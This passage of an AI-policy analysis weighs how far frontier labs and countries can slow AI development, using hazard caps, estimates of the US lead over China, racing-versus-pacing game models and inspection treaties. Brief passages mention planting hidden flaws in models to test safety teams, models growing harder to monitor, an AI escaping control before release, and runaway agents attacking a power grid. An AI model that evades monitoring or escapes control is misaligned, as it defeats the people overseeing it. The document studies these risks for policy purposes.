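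The cap is a hazard of 0.0492 per month, shared among three companies, or about 1.6% each. With no safety research, the final model's hazard would be 2.82 per month, high enough to cause a catastrophe after about 11 days on average. The arithmetic is then:

1. The hazard must fall about 57-fold (2.82 / 0.0492), which takes 5.8 halvings.
2. If all computing power goes to safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, so 5.8 halvings take at least 17.2 months.
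3. Development takes 18 months at full speed, and the deadline allows 12 more, for a total of 30.
4. Safety productivity must therefore be at least 17.2 / 30 = 0.57 of the value that Gan uses.

If productivity were half that value, the research would take 34.4 months and no plan could fulfill both promises. Even 0.57 may not be enough, because the calculation leaves no computing power for development and excludes the step hazard of moving to stronger models.

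The result also depends on the risk at full speed. If that risk were 10% and the cap and productivity stayed the same, the hazard would have to fall only about 4.4-fold, and the minimum productivity would be about 0.21. If the regulator tightened the cap in proportion to the lower risk, the minimum productivity would stay at 0.57.

### Learning first and catching up later

If productivity is at least 0.69 times its value in the scenario, the company can keep both promises by following a plan that Gan calls "learn-then-replay". For the first 12 months, the company uses all its computing power for safety research and makes no capability progress. It then follows the same development path it would have taken at full speed, exactly a year late.

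The plan works because computing power doubles every six months. After the year of research, the company can match its original pace with 12.5% of its computing power instead of 50%, and the remaining 87.5% goes to safety.

At a productivity of 0.69, the plan leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed in the scenario. Customers receive no AI services for the first 30 months, but they lose only 13% of the value they would have received over five years, because services at full speed would have been worth much more in the later years. An AI company that had to earn revenue or repay loans might not survive 30 months without revenue.

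If the regulator could rule out any productivity below the scenario's value, a plan that gives up less service would be enough. The company would spend 7.5 months learning and continue to serve customers during the catch-up, losing 4.1% of five-year services. The chance of catastrophe would again be 8%.

These risks are low because of the plans; the cap alone would allow much higher risk. A hazard that stayed at the cap for all 30 months would add up to a 77% chance of catastrophe, slightly higher than the chance at full speed. A regulator should therefore also limit the total risk over the period.

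### When a pause helps

A month's pause gives researchers time to make later models safer, but the current model remains dangerous in the meantime. If the company later resumes at the same pace, a short pause lowers the total risk when

m × A > w,

where m is the proportion by which a month of research lowers later hazards, A is the total hazard still ahead, and w is the monthly hazard of standing still. At the start of the scenario, m is 0.086, A is 1.39 and w is 0.002. A month's pause therefore removes about 0.12 of hazard and adds almost none.

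Later pauses are worth less because the current model is by then more dangerous and less hazard lies ahead. With the usual 5% of computing power in safety research, a pause raises total risk if it starts after month 15.9. If all the computing power goes to customers instead, a pause raises total risk if it starts after month 14.8.

The best pause in the basic scenario starts immediately, lasts a year and moves capability researchers' computing power to safety. It reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. Starting later is clearly better only if stronger models make safety research much more productive and early findings become less useful. If productivity triples over the period and half of the early knowledge is lost, the best time to start is month 9.2, but waiting until then reduces the remaining risk only from 30% to 27%.

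Under a monthly cap on the hazard, the pause must also begin before the hazard exceeds the cap, which happens at month 13.1 if the company continues at full speed. Even an immediate year-long pause isn't enough to meet the scenario's cap unless the company also keeps extra computing power in safety research after it resumes.

An early pause can reduce risk a little even if safety research achieves nothing. A company that pauses for a year at the start returns with more computing power, so it passes through the later, more dangerous levels faster and lowers its risk by 4.7 percentage points. This assumes that taking a step faster doesn't make it more dangerous. If it does, the pause could increase risk.

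Gan also compares the pacing rules in ten versions of the model with different assumptions about safety research. Minimum shares of computing power lowered the risk by 15 to 71 points, and a pause with extra safety research lowered it by 21 to 68. The lag and the monthly cap sometimes raised the risk, because they slow development late, when models are already dangerous. A regulator unsure how safety research works would therefore do better to require more of it early. But if the research achieves nothing, the minimum shares raise the risk by 5.4 points and the lag raises it by 16.8.

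### How productive is safety research?

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* acknowledges that nobody has measured how much safety research lowers the hazard. The value in the scenario is derived from another judgement by the AI Futures Project, that outside assessors with the power to enforce a risk limit could reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. Gan treats this regime as a year's pause and calculates that, for the pause to have that effect, each month of ordinary safety research must remove 8.3% of every later hazard, which halves the danger about every eight months. Because this rate is derived from a judgement, it isn't evidence that safety research works.

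Jones and Gan also make very different assumptions about how much risk research can remove. In Jones's baseline, half the risk remains however much society spends, whereas Gan assumes that research can reduce the hazard indefinitely. This matters for the cap, because if even 2% of the final model's hazard were impossible to remove, no amount of time would bring the hazard below 0.0492 per month.

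Amodei's claim that today's models make better research subjects suggests that safety research will be more productive than in the past, but OpenAI has found stronger models harder to monitor, which could make it less productive. Neither point shows how much a month of research lowers the hazard.

Automated alignment research, in which AI systems work on making other AI systems safe, might make safety research much more productive. In Gan's scenario, giving safety 20 times as much computing power speeds up learning only 2.7 times, and automated researchers might make better use of the extra power. But faster experiments or higher scores on alignment tests would measure the systems' research output, not how much safer the next model is. The same systems could also speed up capability research, in which case safety might not improve relative to capabilities.

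More direct evidence could come from planting hidden flaws in AI models and measuring what share of them safety teams miss. If teams missed 40% at first and 20% eight months later, on equally difficult models, their progress would match the rate in Gan's scenario. Real dangers may be harder to find than planted ones, so the tests would have to include flaws that developers didn't intend. Researchers would also need to repeat the tests on stronger models, because some safety knowledge may be lost as AI improves. If half of it is lost, learn-then-replay in Gan's model needs a productivity above the scenario's value, instead of 0.69 times that value.

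## Estimating how far one side can slow down alone

A country that slows down alone to make time for safety research gives up some of its lead. If it is seven months ahead, it could in principle stop for seven months before its rival drew level. A government considering a slowdown therefore has to estimate how long its lead is and how fast it would shrink.

People draw opposite conclusions from similar figures. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, Sacks said that the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China", so "every month counts". Amodei thinks the lead gives the United States time to spare.

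### How far ahead the United States is

Most estimates put the best Chinese models between three and ten months behind American ones, but they measure different things. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into one score and compares models' release dates. ChinaTalk builds on that work to estimate how far behind China would be if its companies couldn't follow American ones closely. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* is an older forecast that accounts for chip supplies. The UK AI Security Institute's figures, reported in NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, cover only the cyber skills of open-weight models, which anyone can download. Håvard Tveit Ihle, of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, compared published tests with private ones, according to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*.

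| Estimate | Months behind | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| **Epoch AI** | 7 on average (4 to 14) | Overall capability since 2023 |
| **ChinaTalk** | 6 to 7, or 13 to 14 without close following | Overall capability |
| **AI Futures Project** | 3 to 6 | Forecast of the overall gap |
| **UK AI Security Institute** | 4 to 7 | Cyber skills of open-weight models |
| **Tveit Ihle, published tests** | 4 to 6 | Tests whose questions are public |
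| **Tveit Ihle, private tests** | 8 to 10 | Tests whose questions are secret |

The lower figures probably understate the lead. Tveit Ihle thinks Chinese companies train their models to do well on published tests, perhaps without meaning to. American companies also keep strong models to themselves for a while, so ChinaTalk would add about two months to the lead. But the cyber gap has shrunk from the six to ten months that the institute estimated for most of 2025.

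The overall gap may have grown again by late 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Epoch AI put the open-weight Chinese model GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, and suggests that the gap could reach nine months.

Most of these figures measure how long ago American companies had a model as good as China's best one now, but a lead is the time until China matches today's best American model. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) estimates both for Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July 2026. K3 was about as good as American models from 4.4 to 5.3 months earlier. On current trends, however, Chinese models would not match Anthropic's Mythos Preview until 8.6 to 11 months after its April launch. Three of those months had passed when K3 appeared, so a government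 deciding in July would have had roughly five to eight months left.

The choice of test matters even more. On the Artificial Analysis index, which heavily weights short coding tasks and work by AI agents, K3 was only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind.

### How a follower keeps up

Chinese companies stay this close with far fewer chips. The leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power, which the Institute for Progress estimates should alone put them 13 months ahead. It calculates that Chinese companies make up 6.5 of those months through distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. ChinaTalk's higher figure comes from this calculation, which is rough because there was little evidence on distillation.

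ChinaTalk compares Chinese companies to a cyclist who rides behind the leader, out of the wind. Distillation is the best-documented way they benefit from the leader's work. Toner (2026) told a Senate committee that, by Anthropic's count, three Chinese companies had used over 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its models. In September, Anthropic reported over 180 million messages from five companies in five months, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*.

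Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) tentatively concludes that distillation can bring a company close to the frontier with several times less computing power, but probably not ten times less. The think tank CNAS (2026) also points out that once one Chinese developer has trained on an American model, others can distil from that developer's model.

Followers also save money by waiting. A company that starts a few months later can use methods others have already shown to work and buy training data after its price has fallen. ChinaTalk gives a hypothetical example of two otherwise identical companies, one of which waits and pays a tenth as much for the same data.

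Published research and gossip also help followers catch up. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. But American companies read Chinese research as well, and a follower that understood a new method immediately might still need three months to train a model with it. For these reasons, Epoch AI doubts that copying ideas could make up for having a tenth as much computing power.

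A slowdown would do little to prevent model theft or limit Chinese access to American chips. Spies can steal an unreleased model, and a Chinese company that rents American chips abroad can keep renting them. The White House says Moonshot trained K3 on banned American chips in Thailand, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. If that is true, preventing it requires export controls, whatever pace American companies choose.

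### Whether the follower slows down too

Beijing has shown no wish to slow down. Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* notes that the state newspaper *China Daily* called Amodei's proposal a "self-serving bid for profit". If Chinese companies slow down when American ones do, it will probably be because they have less to copy.

Suppose the leader moves at a fraction s of its usual speed, and the follower moves at a fraction f of the leader's usual speed. A lead of L months then lasts L / (f − s) months. The table shows how many months a seven-month lead would last.

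| | Follower keeps its speed | Follower loses a quarter | Follower loses half |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Leader stops** | 7 | 9.3 | 14 |
| **Leader goes at half speed** | 14 | 28 | The lead does not shrink |

A government planning a full stop should rely mainly on the first column. Chinese companies could still copy American models already on the market, so they might keep most of their speed until they caught up. They would find it harder to pull ahead. ByteDance founder Zhang Yiming told staff in July that distillation could keep closing the gap but would hardly let the company surpass the frontier, according to Hindustan Times.

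It would also be a mistake to combine ChinaTalk's 13-month figure with a follower that slows down, because the figure describes a China that can no longer copy American work and so would have no reason to slow down when America did. If the United States stopped completely, a 13-month lead over that rival would last 13 months, while a seven-month lead over a rival that then slowed to half speed would last 14. Cutting off distillation may therefore lengthen the American lead without letting the United States pause for much longer.

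### Limiting inputs and delaying releases

One of two options ChinaTalk considers for the United States is to limit what companies put into development, such as computing power or the use of AI to automate research. ChinaTalk expects the United States would lose only part of its lead this way. Each further step in capability needs several times more computing power, so a large cut in computing power would reduce progress by less than the size of the cut suggests.

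The Institute for Progress figures give a rough estimate of how much of their lead American companies would lose by using less computing power. If 16 times the computing power gives a 13-month lead, each of the four doublings adds about 3.25 months. American companies that gave up half their computing power would then be 9.75 months ahead of a rival that couldn't distil their models. With distillation, the lead would fall from 6.5 months to about 4.9 if the rival still recovered half the gap, or to 3.25 if it recovered a fixed 6.5 months.

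The other way to slow down is to let companies keep building models but make them hold new ones back for safety tests. In ChinaTalk's example, China gains about six months by following American companies closely, and those companies delay their releases by six months. Chinese companies then lose about six months of new models to learn from, so the balance may hardly change.

For a seven-month gap, the table shows how long China takes to match an American model, counting from the model's completion and from its release.

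| | Months after completion | Months after release |
|---|---|---|
| **No delay** | 7 | 7 |
| **Six-month delay, China needs released models** | 13 | 7 |
| **Six-month delay, China keeps its speed alone** | 7 | 1 |

If China needs the released models, the public gap stays the same and the true lead nearly doubles. If it doesn't, the true lead is unchanged, but the public sees Chinese models only a month behind and may conclude the delay was a disaster. scaling01 thinks something similar happened in July, when K3 seemed to have caught up, partly because American companies were holding back their best models.

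ChinaTalk does not count delayed releases as pacing, because they don't slow the growth of AI capabilities. Companies would still build stronger models and use them internally, so a delay would protect the public from misuse but do much less to protect against an AI that escaped control before release.

### Reasons to trust the lead less

A follower that could advance without relying on the leader would be the most serious problem for ChinaTalk's argument. Chinese companies do innovate, and Chan told a House committee in written testimony that a chip shortage has pushed them to make models more efficient. ByteDance has given up distillation to become self-sufficient, although Zhang admits that it is falling behind as a result. American companies are now pushing others towards self-sufficiency by making distillation harder. Anthropic says its new defences have cut the data that distillers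 collect by 90% to 99%, but warns that attackers will find ways around them.

China would probably need years to become independent, because chips are the main constraint. Tom's Hardware compares a forthcoming Huawei chip, at 2 petaflops (a measure of computing speed), with an Nvidia chip that reaches 50 when running models. It also cites a Reuters report that the Chinese company Zhipu had delayed its releases after the United States made it harder to rent chips abroad. China has abundant electricity, but Qian points out that it is of little use without chips. Epoch AI thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much for two or three years and is unsure what happens after that. A unilateral slowdown is therefore safer soon than in the 2030s, and export controls help make it possible.

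The lead could also be smaller than it looks. Forecasts have been wrong in both directions. Heim, in *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, predicted that China would probably match American models in 2025, but on Epoch AI's measure it stayed at least four months behind. By contrast, Aqib Zakaria recalls in ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* that the United States seemed to be pulling further ahead until GLM-5.2 and K3 came out.

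Hidden progress is harder to account for. The AI Futures Project estimated that DeepSeek had barely 1% of the world's advanced computing power and Google about 15%, and argued that China could catch up by concentrating its chips in one project. If each doubling of chips gains 3.25 months, a project with four times the chips of today's leading Chinese company would gain 6.5 months, or roughly the whole lead. China has not made a concerted effort to do this so far, but an American pause might be a good time to start, and the project's models would not appear in public tests until it released them.

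A leader might also slow down without doing any more safety work. The Chinese telecoms analyst Ma Jihua doubts that American companies would slow down at all, saying in the Global Times article *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* that they all want others to slow down "while they keep running".

### A worked time budget

The longest prudent slowdown is the estimated lead, minus a margin for error, minus the time the leader would need to notice a rival's surge and restart. The numbers below are illustrative and are based on the assumptions that the rival keeps its usual speed and that the leader wants to restart before it falls behind.

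| Months | Short lead | Middle case | Long lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Estimated lead** | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| **Margin for error** | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| **Time to detect a surge** | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| **Time to restart** | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| **Longest full stop** | None | 2 | 5 |
| **Longest period at half speed** | None | 4 | 10 |

Even with the long lead, the leader could stop completely for well under the roughly 12 months that Gan estimates a follower would need to overtake a pausing leader. Going at half speed doubles the time available because the rival gains only half a month every month. Whether two months at a standstill or four at half speed would do more good depends on how productive safety research is under each.

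The table overstates how long a stop could last if the surge is large. If a rival doubled its speed and the United States took three months to detect the surge and restart, the rival would gain six months, which would leave no time for a stop in the middle case. If the United States could detect the surge and restart within one month in total, the rival would gain only two months, and a three-month stop would be possible. Faster detection can therefore be worth more than a longer lead. The Institute for Progress' *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* recommends that American intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI computing power without other countries' help. Companies could also save time by keeping their next training run ready to start.

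Anyone who wants the United States to be clearly ahead at the end also has to subtract the lead it would keep. Keeping a two-month lead would use up the whole budget in the middle case.

The lead time that would allow a slowdown belongs to a country as a whole rather than to any one company. scaling01 finds OpenAI and Anthropic on almost the same path on the Artificial Analysis index, so if either one stopped while the other carried on, it would have hardly any time before it fell behind.

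A country can also use each month of its lead only once. After a two-month stop in the middle case, the lead would be five months, and it would stay there if both countries then moved at the same speed. Subtracting the same margin and the same three months would leave no time for a second stop, even if the next model were alarming.

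## Arranging for rivals to slow down together

A country that slows down can keep its lead as long as its rival also slows down and both keep to the arrangement. But each side might gain by secretly going faster, so both need a reason to comply and a way to find out if the other doesn't.

### When self-interest is enough

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) asks when two companies that care only about profit would slow down without a government forcing them to. Each company can change its speed at any time, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (a race), and its capability is the sum of its past progress. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1. A disaster is possible only while the more capable company is ahead of safety research, and the risk at each moment may rise as the gap grows. A disaster permanently ends both companies' profits. Unlike the players in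 the one-shot race game, the companies see each other's progress and can respond immediately.

A company's profit grows at rate α with its own progress and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both companies' profits grow when they advance equally. They can race at speed 1 or pace at speed g, which keeps them level with safety research and out of danger.

What they do depends on the effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would make a permanent race worth exactly as much as the actual one, where the danger may grow over time. There are three cases:

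- Below (1 − g)(α − β), only racing survives.
- From (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are possible.
- Above (1 − g)α, only pacing survives.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.0, so either permanent pacing or permanent racing is possible at a hazard of 0.9. If g rises to 0.9, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2. A constant hazard of 0.3 is too low to sustain permanent pacing when g is 0.5, but high enough to rule out permanent racing when g is 0.9. Faster safety research lets companies that pace go at 90% of full speed instead of half, so they lose less by holding back.

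The cutoffs come from comparing the hazard with the profit growth that a company gives up by pacing. Racing is faster than pacing by 1 − g. If both companies race, each company's profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β) than if both pace, because each gains from its own extra progress and loses from its rival's. But if the rival races regardless, its progress reduces the company's profit growth by the same amount whether the company races or paces, so a company that paces gives up (1 − g)α.

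In this theorem, "survives" refers to equilibria in which each company's speed depends only on the two companies' current capabilities and the current level of safety research. "Only racing survives" means that always racing is such an equilibrium, and that two companies that start level with safety research don't pace forever in any of these equilibria. "Only pacing survives" means that the pacing strategy is such an equilibrium and always racing isn't. Even under the pacing strategy, a company that is behind races to catch up, and a leader that is already far ahead of safety research never slows down.

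Fudenberg and Koh also prove a stronger result, that perpetual racing is the only possible outcome at low hazard even when companies can respond to past behaviour. It requires the discount rate plus the hazard to exceed (α² + β²)/(α − β), which equals 5 in this example. Their illustrations use a discount rate of 3, so the stronger result doesn't apply here, but permanent pacing is still impossible when the hazard is below 0.5.

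### Why a leader would wait

The pacing strategy requires a leader to let its rival catch up, which seems strange for a profit-seeking company. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the leader's capability is level with safety research and 0.1 units ahead of its rival's. A company moving at full speed gains one unit of capability per unit of time. The effective hazard is 0.9. The table gives the leader's expected payoff per unit of its initial profit, with the first row worked out from their formulas.

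| | Leader's payoff |
|---|---|
| **Leader paces, and the follower paces after catching up** | 0.370 |
| **Leader races** | 0.345 |
| **Leader paces until the follower catches up, then both race** | 0.340 |

Waiting is worthwhile only if the follower will slow down once it has caught up. In that case, the leader gives up a small advantage for permanent safety. Otherwise, it loses its advantage and gains only a brief period without danger.

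A larger lead makes the leader less willing to wait. With a constant hazard of 0.9 and the other numbers unchanged, the leader prefers to race if it is more than about 0.29 units ahead, because its rival would take too long to catch up. A long lead does create room for caution, but it also means the leader gives up more before the two can pace together.

### The threat of renewed racing

Companies can also keep each other from racing with a grim trigger, under which both race from then on if either one speeds up. In the example with a hazard of 0.9, two companies that start level each get a payoff of 0.4 by pacing forever and 0.345 by racing forever. In the basic model, a rival detects cheating immediately, so a company that cheats gets 0.345 instead of 0.4.

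The threat is credible only if each company would want to carry it out. They would if the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α, because racing is then the best response to a rival that races. Fudenberg and Koh show that, under this condition, the companies can sustain permanent pacing whenever both prefer it to a permanent race. When the effective hazard is above that level, the threat to race forever is not credible, but the companies hardly need it because they have enough reason to pace anyway.

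Threats can also support unsafe bargains. If a company's expected profits grow fast enough while it races, the two companies can do better than pacing by taking turns pushing beyond what safety research supports. Each accepts some danger during the other's turn because it will get its own. An arrangement that suits both companies may still be bad for everyone else, because the model includes only lost profits, not the harm a disaster would do to the public.

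### Hidden progress

AI companies use new models internally before they release them, so a rival may not learn about a burst of progress for months. In Fudenberg and Koh's extension, a model becomes public, profitable and dangerous only after a fixed lag. A company that cheats can race for the whole lag before its rival responds, and it keeps the lead it gains.

The next table applies their formula to the same example. It shows what a company gets by cheating, compared with the 0.4 it gets by pacing.

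| Lag before the rival finds out | Payoff from cheating |
|---|---|
| **0** | 0.345 |
| **0.3** | 0.382 |
| **0.61** | 0.400 |
| **1.0** | 0.410 |

At a hazard of 0.9, pacing is stable only if the lag is below about 0.61. At a hazard of 0.6, the limit falls to 0.09, because a company that fears a race less is easier to tempt. If the effective hazard were 1.0 or higher, pacing could survive any lag. These figures can't be converted into months because the time units are arbitrary, but they show that companies need to disclose internal progress fastest when the danger is only moderate.

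### Disagreement about the danger

The model leaves out safety spending and disagreement about the hazard, both of which matter in practice. It treats the speed of safety research, g, as fixed, so neither company can spend more on safety to reduce what it loses by slowing down. It also assumes that both companies know the hazard.

Fudenberg and Koh don't study disagreement about the hazard, but their formulas suggest that, as in the one-shot race game, the less worried side would decide the outcome. Suppose g is 0.5, and one company puts the hazard at 1.2 and the other at 0.4. The less worried company expects 0.417 from racing and 0.4 from pacing, so it races. The worried company can't reduce the danger by holding back, because the danger depends on whichever company is ahead. It would only lose profits, so it races too.

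A smaller disagreement does less damage. If the two companies put the hazard at 0.6 and 0.9, both prefer pacing to a race, but the lag in disclosing their progress has to be under 0.09 to satisfy the company that puts the hazard at 0.6.

The model has only two companies. A third that ignored the arrangement could take the lead and expose all three to danger, just as the less worried company could. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China, but a government wants more than profit and may value being ahead much more than a company does.

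### Why an agreement has a clock

A pause becomes harder to sustain the longer it lasts, even if both countries comply fully. Gan shows why in *Agreements Have a Clock*. During a pause, neither country improves its models, but both keep adding chips. A country that cheats late in the pause has more computing power than one that cheats early, so it can improve its models by the same amount in less time, leaving its rival less time to respond.

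In Gan's example, the follower is again six months behind when the pause begins, and the agreement is for 36 months. Inspectors have some chance of finding cheating each month, and more inspection raises that chance. A country that discovers cheating in time restarts its own programme.

Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 1.0 if both race and 3.2 if it cheats without being caught in time. A cheat who is caught gets 1.0. Cheating doesn't pay off if the chance of being caught in time is at least 32%, since 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0 ≈ 2.5. As the time to respond shrinks, inspectors have to work harder to keep the chance at 32%. But each country gains only 1.5 from mutual compliance over a race, so neither will accept inspections that reduce its payoff by more than that. Under Gan's assumptions, inspections that reduce the payoff by 1.5 produce 0.056 findings a month.

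| Month of the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Findings needed per month |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 12.0 | 0.032 |
| **12** | 8.6 | 0.045 |
| **18** | 7.1 | 0.054 |
| **24** | 5.7 | 0.067 |

The agreement is worth keeping until month 18.9, when the required inspections become more expensive than either country will accept. If inspections cost half as much, it lasts at least until month 31.8, after which the rest of the pause is too short for a country that cheats to catch up. If they cost twice as much, the agreement can't begin. With either a two-month delay in restarting the leader's programme or computing power that doubles every three months instead of every six, the agreement lasts only until month 10.9 instead of month 18.9.

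In this game, a 32% chance of detection is enough to make cheating unattractive, but a country that cheated anyway would go undetected 68% of the time. Few governments would accept that risk to their security. Raising the chance of detection to 90% at the start of the pause would lower each country's payoff by about 5.2, more than three times what it gains from the agreement.

Agreements are harder between countries that are nearly equal. A follower with as much computing power as the leader, but six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much inspection, which is too expensive unless inspection becomes cheaper. China's shortage of chips may therefore make an agreement easier to sustain, but it also gives China a reason to wait until it is stronger before signing.

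The agreement lasts longer, until month 25.5, if both countries also commit to the same safety research, because this makes compliance more valuable. A limit on chips would address the cause of the breakdown directly, since the time needed to catch up would stop shrinking if neither country's computing power grew. Gan treats the growth of computing power as given, so the paper doesn't work out how countries could agree on such a limit. Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a US–China agreement, includes a five-year pause from 2035 to 2040, so it would need much cheaper inspections or some other way to make the agreement last.

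### How much a joint pause reduces the risk

In Gan's simulation, a 12-month pause by both countries leaves a 27% chance of catastrophe, only slightly lower than if the leader pauses alone. The main advantage of an agreement is that it allows a longer pause, because a leader that pauses alone for more than 12 months loses its lead. The next table shows how much the results depend on when the danger ends.

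| | Danger ends when the first country finishes | Danger ends only when both finish |
|---|---|---|
| **Both race** | 80% | 99% |
| **Leader alone pauses for 12 months** | 29% | 94% |
| **Both pause for 24 months** | 7% | 79% |

"Finishes" means building an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The first column assumes that whoever gets there first can protect the whole world, for example by using its AI to contain the other country's. The second column assumes that the follower later builds an equally powerful AI, and that its safety programme learns half as fast as the leader's does at full speed. Anyone who quotes the 7% should be able to defend the assumption behind it.

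The inspection game's payoffs are invented and assume milder dangers than these simulated risks. When Gan puts the simulated risks into the game, an agreement to pause works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather let the follower cheat than restart, and the follower knows it. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the agreement lasts only until month 0.1, because avoiding a race is worth less to both countries. The 18.9 months is therefore not a guide to how long a real treaty could last.

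Gan counts cheating as successful if the follower overtakes the frozen leader, even though in the simulation the leader would restart when the pause ends and still finish first. If only finishing first mattered, the follower would gain little by cheating.

### Checking that a rival complies

Computing power is easier to monitor than ideas, because large training runs need thousands of specialised chips, and the data centres that hold them use a lot of electricity. Under Plan A, each country would declare its chips, inspectors would count them and audit the data centres, and companies could train models only in audited facilities. Researchers would also have to work more openly.

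Counting chips doesn't show what people use them for. Yonadav Shavit proposed one solution in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training, and the developer would keep a record of the whole training run. Inspectors could then repeat small parts of the run and check that the results matched the snapshots. Inspectors would also track chips from the factory, since they can't check chips they don't know about.

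Any agreement that limits computing power weakens as training methods become more efficient, because anyone hiding chips can do more with them. The limits would have to fall over time, and countries might disagree each time about how far.

An AI agreement would need more than a way to detect violations. Gan recounts that an American assessment of START, the treaty that limited American and Soviet nuclear weapons, listed three tasks: collecting information, judging whether a violation matters, and responding in time. An AI agreement would need all three. Inspectors might notice an undeclared training run within weeks, but governments might then argue for months about whether it is significant.

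Inspections are also risky for the country being inspected. Gan cites the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security. In AI, an inspector who can confirm what a company is training might also learn how to copy it or where to attack it. Gan's inspection cost covers only resources, so it leaves out this security risk, which may be both governments' main objection.

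### Deterrence by sabotage

If countries can't agree on inspections, they might still restrain each other by threatening to wreck each other's AI projects. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) under the name "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. A country wouldn't try to dominate the world through AI because it would expect its rivals to sabotage it, beginning with spying and covert cyberattacks and going as far as strikes on its data centres.

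In Gan's game, when a race would be extremely dangerous, a leader can't credibly threaten to answer cheating by racing too, since that would make everyone less safe. Sabotage could be a more credible threat. Disabling the cheating country's data centre would slow the race down, so a government that fears the race might be more willing to do it.

In *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that the comparison with nuclear weapons holds. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, whereas a country can't easily see how close its rival is to a decisive AI or agree on which step should trigger sabotage. Nobody knows whether attacking an AI project would stop it or only delay it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also note that technological advances can end deterrence, for example if a country learns to protect its data centres or to train models across many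 hidden ones.

The most worrying possibility is that a government wrongly believes its rival is about to succeed and bombs a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons. Sabotage therefore requires reliable information about the rival at least as much as a treaty does, yet it gives both sides a strong reason to hide that information. It is more plausible as a last resort to back up an agreement than as a replacement for one.

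### What companies had promised by December 2026

The arrangements in force by the end of 2026 were much weaker than any of these models require. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI). It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. These measures might make a company more careful, but they don't set a common pace, so a company could race without breaking them.

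Amodei wants outside evaluators embedded in every frontier company, and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has matched Anthropic's promise to admit them. This arrangement comes closer to what Fudenberg and Koh's model requires. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten or remove the lag before rivals learn about a company's internal progress, which would make cheating less attractive.

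That benefit depends on whom the evaluators tell, because reports that go only to the company or its board do nothing to reassure a rival. An evaluator who could announce that a company had gone faster than an agreed limit, without revealing how, would shorten the lag while protecting trade secrets. The companies would also need to agree on the limit. Even a perfect system among American companies would not track progress in China.

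### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China agreed in September to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to open a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses Trump's term where the Chinese one says "AI".

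The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If runaway American AI agents broke into a Chinese power grid, for example, the United States would need to convince China quickly that it hadn't ordered an attack. But the September statements left the details open. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks what counts as an incident and who would staff each end of the channel. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology policy specialist Paul Triolo says each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on when to notify each other.

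Trump and Xi Jinping met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Back in Washington the next day, Trump announced that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. He did not say what these would be or when the two governments would negotiate them (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). The announcement was still a notable change for Trump, who had argued that regulation would help China win.

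The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was more specific. He said both leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The Chinese foreign ministry said that AI should remain under human control but mentioned no specific limits on military systems, according to the Czech site Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. In 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden had made a narrower commitment to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the new understanding, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

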